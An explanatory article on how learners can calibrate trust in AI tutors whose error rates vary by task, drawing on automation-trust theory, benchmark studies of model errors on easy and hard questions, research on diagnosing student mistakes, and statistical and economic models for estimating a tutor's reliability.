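# Trust calibration for AI tutors: how far to rely on answers whose error rate varies with the task

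## What does it mean to calibrate trust in an AI tutor?

An AI tutor is a language model that a learner uses to explain an idea, give a hint, check work or answer a question. It may be a product made for schools or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. In an annual survey of UK undergraduates, the share using AI in at least one way rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026 (cited in Hossain and Nawmi, 2026, *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*). AI tutors make more mistakes on some kinds of task than on others. Calibrating trust in a tutor means matching one's confidence in its answers to how often they are right.

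A student in a first statistics course asks an AI tutor three questions in one evening. The first is to solve 3x + 5 = 20. The second is which test suits an experiment that measured the same patients four times but lost some of them before the end. The third is which of two lines on an uploaded chart rises faster between 2010 and 2015. The tutor answers all three in the same fluent prose, and the student must decide whether to accept, check or ignore each answer. The student can check the algebra in seconds by putting x = 5 back into the equation. Checking the chart answer takes a second, careful look at the chart. The statistics answer is much harder to check, because knowing which test applies is what the student is trying to learn.

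### Trust and reliance

Most research on this problem starts from work on aircraft, ships and industrial plants. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which here means what the student does with the tutor's answer.

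Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, in this case trust. That attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not lead to an act. Self-confidence, workload, lack of time and the effort of using the system also play a part. A student may trust the tutor with charts and still not ask, because reading the chart is quicker than uploading it. Students may also turn more often to a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students who trusted teaching staff more than AI but turned to AI more, since it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show why a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what learners do.

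Whether reliance is appropriate depends on both the answer and the learner. If each answer is right or wrong, and the learner eventually accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Learner accepts the answer | Learner rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the learner accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right answers that the learner rejects. Appropriate reliance is the share of all answers that the learner correctly accepts or rejects.

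These shares can mislead when read on their own. Suppose a tutor gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A student who accepts everything has an over-reliance of 100%, an under-reliance of zero and an appropriate reliance of 80%. A classmate who rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones has an over-reliance of 40% and an under-reliance of 15%. The classmate's appropriate reliance is also 80%, but only the classmate is telling right answers from wrong ones. Some researchers therefore want more than a good score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and adopts a definition that requires people to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and to act on the difference. By that standard, accepting everything an accurate system produces counts only as compliance.

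The table also simplifies by leaving out checking, which is a step towards accepting or rejecting an answer. It leaves out partial reliance too, though Lee and See concede that reliance is often a matter of degree. Finally, it doesn't separate right answers from useful ones. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) coded 315 conversations between college students and ChatGPT and found that they needed four labels for each: whether the response was factually correct, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. For example, a true statement about the wrong statistical test would be factually correct but wouldn't address the student's question.

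### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Parasuraman and Riley drew an earlier version of the distinction between over- and under-reliance in 1997, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system unchallenged for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

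Lee and See attribute misuse and disuse in part to a mismatch between people's trust in a system and its capability. They describe how well the two match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely a person's trust corresponds to the system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so when resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or to a particular moment and situation (temporal specificity).

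Some invented figures show how these properties differ. Suppose the tutor is right on 98% of algebra questions like the student's, 80% of statistics questions and 62% of chart questions, and the three kinds are equally common. A student who expects 80% on every kind has the average right but no resolution, and will waste effort checking algebra while accepting too many chart readings. A more suspicious student expects 78%, 60% and 42%, which is 20 points too low each time but correctly reflects the differences between the kinds. This student knows which answers most need checking, which may matter more in practice than having the average right. Lee and See single out resolution and specificity as critical when a system's performance depends heavily on context, as a tutor's does when its error rate varies with the task.

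Some evidence suggests that people can adjust their trust separately for each task. In the factory experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. This is harder with an AI tutor, because it handles algebra, statistics and chart reading in the same chat window, and students have to work out for themselves where one task ends and another begins. Some students do draw such distinctions, even within a single response. *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, a 2026 study of students' chatbot use, found a pattern it sums up as "trust the form, verify the content", in which students often accepted the structure of a response and rejected its specifics.

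Temporal specificity is harder to maintain. A tutor's capability can change overnight when its maker swaps the underlying model or adds a calculator, but trust changes more slowly. Lee and See describe work in which a fault affected trust most strongly at once, and the remaining effect faded exponentially. An equation of this form accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. People also learn what a system can do mostly by using it, so a student who stopped asking the tutor about charts last year may never find out that it now reads them well.

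Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that calibrated trust requires a user to understand, at least roughly, what a system can do, when it tends to succeed and where it fails. Without that understanding, users fall back on surface cues and prior attitudes. Haritz and colleagues also distinguish trust, which belongs to the user, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the system. Making a tutor more accurate raises its trustworthiness but may not raise learners' trust. Raising trust without improving the tutor is harmful if learners already believe too much of what they read, so Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust."

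### The model's calibration and the learner's

Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. For them, it is a property of the model's confidence scores and doesn't involve the user. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct, and likewise for every other probability.

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without showing which answers are wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its scores lack discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher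 confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Calibration and discrimination apply to people as well as to models, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured both in each. The researchers recorded the probabilities that three language models assigned to their answers. They then showed 122 people the questions and the models' ordinary written explanations, but not the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's mean confidence and the share of its answers that were correct, giving larger groups more weight. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions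 this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. People were also worse at discriminating between correct and incorrect answers, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with about 0.75 for the models on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. They were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers had picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. All three models are now long superseded, so these accuracy figures are out of date. The finding that matters for tutoring is that the models' internal scores could help identify which answers to doubt, but their written answers conveyed little of that information to readers.

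A learner's trust can be well calibrated even when the model's confidence is not, or the reverse. Suppose a tutor is right only seven times in ten when it says "I am certain." The tutor is badly calibrated, but a student who has noticed this pattern and expects those answers to be right about 70% of the time has well-calibrated trust.

Discrimination also differs from Lee and See's resolution. The terms overlap in the literature, but here resolution concerns kinds of task and discrimination concerns single answers. A student may know that the tutor gets 62% of chart questions right and still not know whether a particular answer is right. The student can use the rate to decide when to check an answer, but needs some knowledge of charts to check it.

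### How a tutor differs from other advisers

Tutoring differs on that last requirement from the settings in which researchers first studied trust in machines. Pilots and plant operators are trained in the task that the machine performs. Many experiments on AI advice likewise ask participants for their own judgment, then show them the machine's and count how often they switch. Learners often have no prior answer to compare with the AI's because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, they may consult it first.

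So the more help students need, the less able they are to judge it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of how programming courses should adapt to AI, observes that fluent output can persuade learners most when they have the least independent knowledge to challenge it. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, when participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. This is consistent with the review's observation, though the participants were paid volunteers, not students. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, describe a broader pattern from decades of automation research, in which novices rely on automation too much and experts too little. Their own data are comments on YouTube videos, so for tutoring the pattern is more a reasonable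 expectation than a measured result. It will also vary by task, because some answers are far easier to verify than to find. In the algebra question, for example, a student who could not have solved the equation can still substitute the solution and see that it works.

The other difference is the goal. A physician who follows correct advice from a diagnostic system has done well by the patient, even if the physician could not have managed alone. In tutoring, what the student can do alone matters most, because the exam or the next course will test it. Accepting a right answer, the top left cell of the table, is therefore not a clear success. A student who copies a correct solution has relied appropriately by every measure given above but may have learned nothing. Using help, even correct help, in place of the effort that produces learning is called excessive help use.

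Hossain and Nawmi go further and reject calibration as the right frame. They argue that the concern in education has shifted from whether the immediate decision is accurate to how the student's thinking develops over time, and that reliance is better understood as a set of different behaviours than as a quantity to match to a system's accuracy. They distinguish four behaviours: planned and critical use, delegation of surface tasks such as proofreading, wholesale outsourcing, and back-and-forth dialogue. Their case is strongest in their own field of academic writing, where a draft is neither right nor wrong and so there is no error rate to match. It is weaker for the student with the three questions, because the choice of statistical test can be wrong, and a student who engages thoughtfully and at length with a wrong explanation may only learn the error more thoroughly. For tasks with checkable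 answers, calibration seems necessary but not sufficient.

Learners need more from a tutor than correct answers. In interviews for *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, one pupil stopped reading a solution to a junior-high problem when they noticed it used high-school material. Another participant lost confidence when the system brought in the cotangent. The table would count rejecting a correct solution as under-reliance. But these pupils were preparing for an exam where they would have to write out the method themselves, so a proof they could not yet follow or reproduce was of little use.

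## How does a tutor's error rate change with the difficulty of the task?

Within a single kind of task, language models' errors tend to become more common as questions get harder. But researchers have struggled to find a level of difficulty at which errors vanish, and models can fail most on the kinds of task that people find easiest. It may therefore be unsafe to accept an AI tutor's answers to easy questions and check only its answers to hard ones. That rule is sound for most human tutors, because someone who can solve a differential equation can nearly always add two fractions. It would solve much of the calibration problem for AI tutors too, but only if their errors increased with difficulty and were rare below some level.

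### Difficulty and errors in earlier models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open research project BigScience. The models came out between 2020 and 2023, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the method is worth following step by step.

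The researchers built five sets of questions. One contained sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each, and another contained anagrams of 3 to 20 letters. The geography questions were about finding the largest city within a given distance of another city. The science set mixed basic multiple-choice questions with graduate-level ones in biology, physics and chemistry. The last set contained practical text-handling tasks, such as extracting the domain from an email address or putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

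The researchers needed one scale of difficulty to compare the sets. In a first human study, paid online participants, mostly non-experts, judged how hard questions were and tried to solve some of them. For each set, the researchers chose the feature of a question that best tracked these judgments: the number of carries in a sum, the number of letters in an anagram, how little known the city was, or the amount of text to read and change. Science questions already had human difficulty ratings. The researchers converted each measure to a score from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of ordinary people whom participants expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50, and naming the largest city within 98 km of Altea scores 93.

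The models received every question in 15 different wordings, and their answers were sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. In an avoidant answer, the model declines the question or says nothing that could count as an answer. This is less harmful than a wrong answer because the user can see that the model has failed.

Models gave fewer correct answers as difficulty rose, so people's expectations helped predict where a model would fail. But models also made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and it still made errors on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the effect on a user with a model that adds 50-digit numbers, then fails at "Add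 3913 and 92", but succeeds when the request reads "3913 + 92 =".

Hard questions weren't safe either, because the models were rarely more likely to decline them than easier ones. Early models often produced text that nobody could mistake for an answer. Later models, trained to follow instructions, replaced much of that text with plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

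A second human study tested whether users could make up for this by checking. Participants saw models' outputs and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Over most of the difficulty range, they often made the dangerous mistake of marking a wrong answer as correct. This was rare only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check by comparing the letters. Participants could recognise hard questions as hard, yet they still accepted many wrong answers to them.

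None of the 32 models reasoned at length before answering or used tools such as a calculator. Those techniques might have created the safe region that the study did not find.

### Elementary questions in late 2026

Errors on easy questions are now much rarer but have not disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind published in November, tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary prompts. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The benchmark includes a family only if at least three out of four people solved its original without tools.

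They ran each prompt six times on each model. Single-try accuracy (pass@1) is the share of tries that are right. A stricter measure, family pass^4, is the probability that four tries at each of a family's four prompts, 16 in total, are all right. If a model answered a prompt correctly c times out of 6, the probability that four tries picked at random from those six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. This is 1 when c is 6, 1/3 when c is 5, 1/15 when c is 4, and 0 when c is 3 or less. The family's score is the product of these probabilities for its four prompts.

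Suppose a model tries each of the four prompts in a family six times and misses only once, on the fourth prompt. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

The table gives both measures for the five best models and, for comparison, a lower-ranked flagship and a small, fast model.

| Model | Right in a single try | Right in all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
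| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five average 85.8% on the stricter measure, so about one in seven sets of 16 tries contains at least one error. The single-try figure gives the chance that one particular answer is right. The stricter figure matters when learners assume that the tutor will get a question right because it got the last one of that kind right, as they are likely to do often. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors in only one of the four prompts, and failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others. A learner can therefore see several correct answers to near-identical questions just before a wrong one.

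Asking the same question again may not expose an error. GPT-6.2 Astra is right on 97.8% of tries, so if its errors fell at random, it would get everything in a set of 16 right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). The actual figure is 92.4% because its errors cluster on a few prompts that it gets wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from prompts that a model failed in all six tries.

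Misreading images is also a major source of errors. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to misperceiving a picture, most often a position or direction (31%) or a count (23%). A second model attributed 72% to the same cause. Many wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model being tested had responded to a more familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed.

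Tasks that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models. Across 19 subcategories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites and 0 that they were unrelated. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They did well at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest subcategories.

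It is uncertain how far this reversal holds outside the benchmark. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the benchmark collects models' weak spots rather than sampling what people ask. This filter may have helped create the reversal, because a simple picture may be enough to make a model fail, while a text puzzle that does so may have to be fiddly enough to make people fail too. The human raters also worked without calculators or copy and paste, which makes slips more likely in the text tasks where models are strong. The weak spots seem durable, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the prompts.

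### Error rates in tutoring work

Benchmarks give a model clean questions, but a tutor often has to respond to what a student has written. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 gave to 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich. GPT-4 received the lecturers' correct solutions with the students' answers, so it didn't have to solve the problems itself. Even so, 167 pieces of feedback (7%) contained at least one error, under a broad definition that included anything likely to mislead a beginner.

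The reported figures imply an error rate of 2.6% in feedback on students' correct answers and 11% in feedback on incorrect ones. Errors showed no consistent pattern by topic or type of task. The model made no errors on 13 of the 38 exercises, but made 30 or more on each of two others. In one of those two, it gave the wrong quartiles because it kept using an old table after the previous exercise had introduced a new one. In the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household has children, as the number of children. Neither mistake has much to do with how advanced the statistics is.

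Most students would notice some of the errors, such as the birds and fish that GPT-4 added to a question about cats and dogs. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about fluent explanations that are wrong, because a beginner may learn them. Several pieces of feedback, for instance, confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't.

GPT-4 powered a course assistant available to about 2,000 students at three American universities. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 conversations per course and judged most of the answers correct and helpful, with a small share unhelpful or wrong. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

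Error rates are higher on specialised material, even with newer models. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 multiple-choice questions for a university course on interactive visual data analysis, a subject they chose because models had probably seen little of it in training. Each question had four options, and the number of correct ones varied. GPT-5.2 judged 85% to 89% of the options correctly, depending on the prompt, but got all four right on only 50% to 66% of the questions. These results are consistent, since a model with an independent 88% chance of judging each option correctly would get all four right about 60% of the time. A student may therefore see that most of a tutor's statements are true and still have the wrong answer to the whole question.

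The researchers also compared the seven questions that were hardest for students with the seven that were hardest for four models on average. Three questions were on both lists. Chance alone would produce an average overlap of less than one, so student difficulty was somewhat useful for predicting which questions would be hardest for the models, but it did not identify the other four.

Teachers also use language models to grade short written answers. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from studies in which models scored children's answers to the same ten questions. Hardy measured how well the models agreed with human scorers, correcting for chance and penalizing large disagreements more heavily. Agreement between human scorers, which Hardy used to measure how hard each question was to score, did not predict how well the models did. Some of the questions that people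 scored most consistently were among those that models scored worst. Models did worse on reading questions than on science questions, which Hardy attributes to the need to interpret meaning.

This is weaker evidence than the 890 results suggest. The estimated relationship was near zero, but with only ten questions it was imprecise, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. Many of the results also come from older models, and a question that is hard to score isn't necessarily hard to answer.

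### Solving a problem and diagnosing a mistake

In the Munich exam, feedback was about four times as likely to contain an error when the student was wrong as when the student was right. One probable reason is that diagnosing a mistake is a different task from solving the problem. The tutor must read what the student did, find the first wrong step and work out what led to it, and models have trouble with each of these.

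Eleven models from 2025 had trouble even reading students' work when it contained mistakes. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, showed them 2,030 images of handwritten or hand-drawn answers to school maths problems and asked questions about each. The models did worst on questions about whether the work was correct and what errors it contained. Even when they only had to describe the work, they scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower if it contained an error than they did on correct work for the same problem.

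Messy handwriting explains only part of the gap. The lead author redrew 336 of the answers neatly, and the gap remained for all four models retested on them. A more likely cause is that models describe a correct solution instead of the student's actual work. In one example, a student had drawn 12 squares instead of the correct 9, and the model reported 9. In 29% to 35% of the cases where models misdescribed work that contained an error, their answer matched what students with correct work had done.

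Being able to solve a problem helps a model find errors in someone else's solution, but doesn't make it reliable at doing so. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) compares how well GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve problems with how well they find the earliest error in a worked solution. Both models were much better at finding the error on problems they could solve themselves. But a large gap between solving and assessing remained, and performance was low on solutions that contained an error.

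*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that older models were poor at finding the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when given a reference solution. Giving them a corrected version of the student's own solution helped much more, so part of the difficulty may be comparing two different routes to an answer. The paper concludes that general problem-solving ability has little bearing on error detection, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4 and GPT-5 results. Whether or not that conclusion holds, a tutor's right answer to a problem is poor evidence that its diagnosis of a student's attempt is also right.

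Working out the cause of a mistake is harder still. *MalruleLib* (2026) tests whether a model can infer a student's faulty rule from examples and predict the wrong answer it would give on a new problem. Models were far better at solving problems than at predicting these wrong answers. The paper suggests this is because training data contain many correct solutions but few examples of wrong procedures applied consistently.

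Noticing a mistake is also a separate ability from naming its cause. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested small open models on both. Mistral-7B was the best at noticing mistakes but the worst at diagnosing them, choosing the right misconception from a list of 55 at most 25.5% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B was only moderate at noticing mistakes but the best at diagnosing them, with 54.5%. Accuracy was lowest for conceptual misunderstandings, where a student arguably needs a tutor most.

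Larger models from 2026 do not clearly avoid the problem. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 100 episodes from transcripts of an online service in which human tutors teach school maths. They asked the models why each student had failed. The models could answer that the student was unsure, used figures from another problem, chose the wrong operation, held a wrong mathematical idea or made a slip in the working, or that the transcript held too little information to tell.

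Two researchers had labelled the same episodes and settled their disagreements. The models' agreement with the final labels ranged from 0.52 to 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model, reached 0.59 at its highest reasoning setting, so more reasoning brought no clear gain.

The two researchers' initial agreement was also 0.59, so the task is hard for people as well. But this comparison favors the models, because the final labels came from the same two people, and each of them probably matched those labels more often than they had matched each other. Cohn and colleagues also deliberately picked many episodes whose causes are hard to tell apart, so agreement on ordinary ones may be higher.

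The models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.76 to 0.78, partly because they all tended to identify conceptual gaps where the researchers did not. A student who made an arithmetic slip may then get a lesson on an idea they already understand. Asking a second chatbot would be a weak check, because it would often make the same mistake.

### What "difficulty" can mean

Difficulty for people is only one factor that can make a task hard for a model. It predicts errors fairly well when questions are of one kind and range from very easy to very hard, as in the five sets that Zhou and colleagues built. It is much less useful for comparing different kinds of task, or for predicting errors on single items within one kind. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared small and mid-sized models with people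 on a newspaper puzzle in which players make words from seven given letters, using success rates from 10,000 solvers for each puzzle. The correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.28 to 0.42. Models almost always missed "data", "loll" and "acai", which 83% to 91% of people found. A model's own rating of a question's difficulty is another possible predictor, but it also has problems.

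Longer tasks can lower models' success rates far more than people's. In the same puzzles, people's success rate fell by a factor of 1.3 from the shortest words to the longest, while that of small models fell by a factor of up to 71. Several of the difficulty scores in the 2024 study also largely measure length, since they count carries, letters or words. Reasoning before answering can prevent much of this decline on tasks with many steps. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-try score on mathematical and rule-following tasks was 55.1% at its low reasoning setting and 97.5% at its high one. A long calculation therefore calls for more caution when the tutor runs on a small model or answers without reasoning first.

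Image input is the best-supported predictor of errors in current models. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the 16-try measure for families of text prompts and 64% to 89% for families with images. More reasoning barely helps with images. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 66.8% on visual tasks at the low reasoning setting and 69.9% at the high one. The gap between text and images varies widely by model, from 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. To the student with three questions, the chart may look no harder than the algebra, but questions with images carry a higher risk of error.

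An unfamiliar curriculum also raises the error rate, but with some models a teacher can lower it by adding course material to the prompt. When Stamatakis and colleagues added the relevant lecture slides, GPT-5.2 got 81% to 87% of the questions fully right, up from 50% to 66%. The questions were the same, so many of the earlier errors must have come from missing course content rather than difficult reasoning. The much smaller Mistral-7B did worse with the slides, judging 62% to 69% of options correctly, compared with 73% to 75% without them.

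Ambiguity is the least studied of these meanings. In ten cases in the Munich exam, students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income went with 0.3021 euros more in holiday spending. GPT-4 marked them wrong, probably because the lecturers' solution also gave the figure as 30 cents and nobody had specified the unit. In another exercise, the course had taught two valid ways to calculate the chi-squared statistic, and the feedback showed one formula while explaining the other. These cases show that ambiguity can cause errors, but Herklotz and colleagues did not vary the ambiguity to measure how many errors it causes. The closest thing to a test is Hardy's null result, since human scorers disagree partly because an answer or a scoring guide can be read in more than one way.

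## Can the error rate be known before the learner relies on an answer?

Images and unfamiliar course material make errors more likely, but that alone doesn't give a student the error rate for a particular chart question. An estimate could come from the student's own record of checked answers, the model's stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, whether the model declines to answer, or a separate program trained to predict errors. Each of these carries some information, but none is accurate enough to replace checking on tasks where the tutor often fails.

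### The learner's own track record

The most direct method is to check some answers and count the errors. This requires an answer key or another way to check them, and more checks than most people would expect. Suppose a student checks 20 of the tutor's algebra answers and finds no errors. A tutor that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, so the student can't rule out a 5% error rate.

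The usual way to express this is an upper bound. If the true error rate is e and errors are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 20 checked answers contain no errors, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 14%. With no errors in 60 answers the bound is about 5%, and with none in about 300 it is 1%. One error in 20 answers raises the bound from 14% to about 22%.

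The formula holds only if the student notices every error. A student who recognises only half of the tutor's wrong answers can see 20 answers in a row with no apparent errors from a tutor with an error rate of up to 28%. Counting therefore works well for algebra but badly for choosing a statistical test, where the student may record a wrong answer as a success. The checked answers must also be a fair sample, because students who check only the answers that are quick to check will learn little about the others.

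The bound also depends on the task class, the group of tasks that the student treats as alike. If the 20 checked answers were all in statistics, with 15 calculations and 5 choices of test, treating them as one class would give a bound of 14%. Splitting them into two classes would give 18% for calculations and 45% for choosing a test. The broad class gives a tighter bound, but for a mixture of tasks that the next question may not resemble. A narrow class fits the next question better but has too few checks to give a useful bound. No formula determines how broad a class should be, although a switch from text to images is a better reason to start a new class than a switch to a more advanced chapter. Even within a narrow class, errors can be unexpected, as when models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed one of four near-identical prompts.

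A track record can also go out of date when a new model replaces the old one. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined or admitted that it didn't know. In September, it reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A student who had learned when to doubt the older model would have had to learn this again for the new one. Published test results can change too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI kept changing some of Astra's figures after the launch.

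### Why a good average can mislead

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models the student's problem mathematically. He asks what an AI system's uneven performance on similar questions means for users. They may know how good the system is on average, but they care about how reliable it is on the task they have.

Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number that drifts randomly along the line, so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart they are. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and fills each gap by drawing a straight line between the known points on either side. For a task at x, between known points a and b, its expected squared error is

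(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6, so wide gaps are riskier than narrow ones.

Users also meet wide gaps more often than a count of the gaps would suggest. Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected squared error for that task is 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would imply.

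The user gains 1 − σ²/q from relying on an answer, where σ² is the expected squared error and q is the user's tolerance for error. Tolerance is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who can't see the gaps has to accept or reject the tool as a whole, and should accept it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who can see them relies on the tool only where σ² is below q, and so always gets some value from it. When q equals 1/(3λ), the first user only breaks even, while Gans's formula gives the second about a third of the value of a tool that never errs.

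Better models have more known points and smaller gaps between them, but their reliability is still uneven, and the gap around a random task is still twice the average. Users can learn from experience where the gaps are, and Gans derives a limit on how fast they can learn. Learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Both seem likely for a chatbot that answers questions on every school subject.

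Gans does not fit this theory to data, and the doubling depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line. Students' questions probably cluster around standard textbook material, which is common in models' training data, so students may meet fewer wide gaps than the theory implies. Even without the doubling, knowing which answers are risky is valuable, including when the average is poor, and Gans notes that a noisy signal of local risk would provide part of that value.

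### The model's confidence and difficulty ratings

The easiest signal to get is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Getting it takes one more prompt and no answer key, and the estimate applies to the specific question rather than to a whole class of questions. But it helps only if it differs between right and wrong answers and the learner acts on it.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single verified answer. In separate chats, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. These ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.185). The correlation would be strongly negative if the ratings identified the problems the models were likely to get wrong.

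Akimitsu also gave the models a second version of each problem with an added passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The table groups the results by the model's rating of the original problem.

| Model's difficulty rating | Right on the original | Right with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 49% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 53% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 49% |
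| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 32% |

The ratings identified the hardest problems but barely distinguished among the others. About a third of the answers were wrong even on the problems models rated easiest. The hardest-rated group contained 17% of the model-problem pairs and roughly 27% of the errors on the original problems. A student who checked only that group would have missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers.

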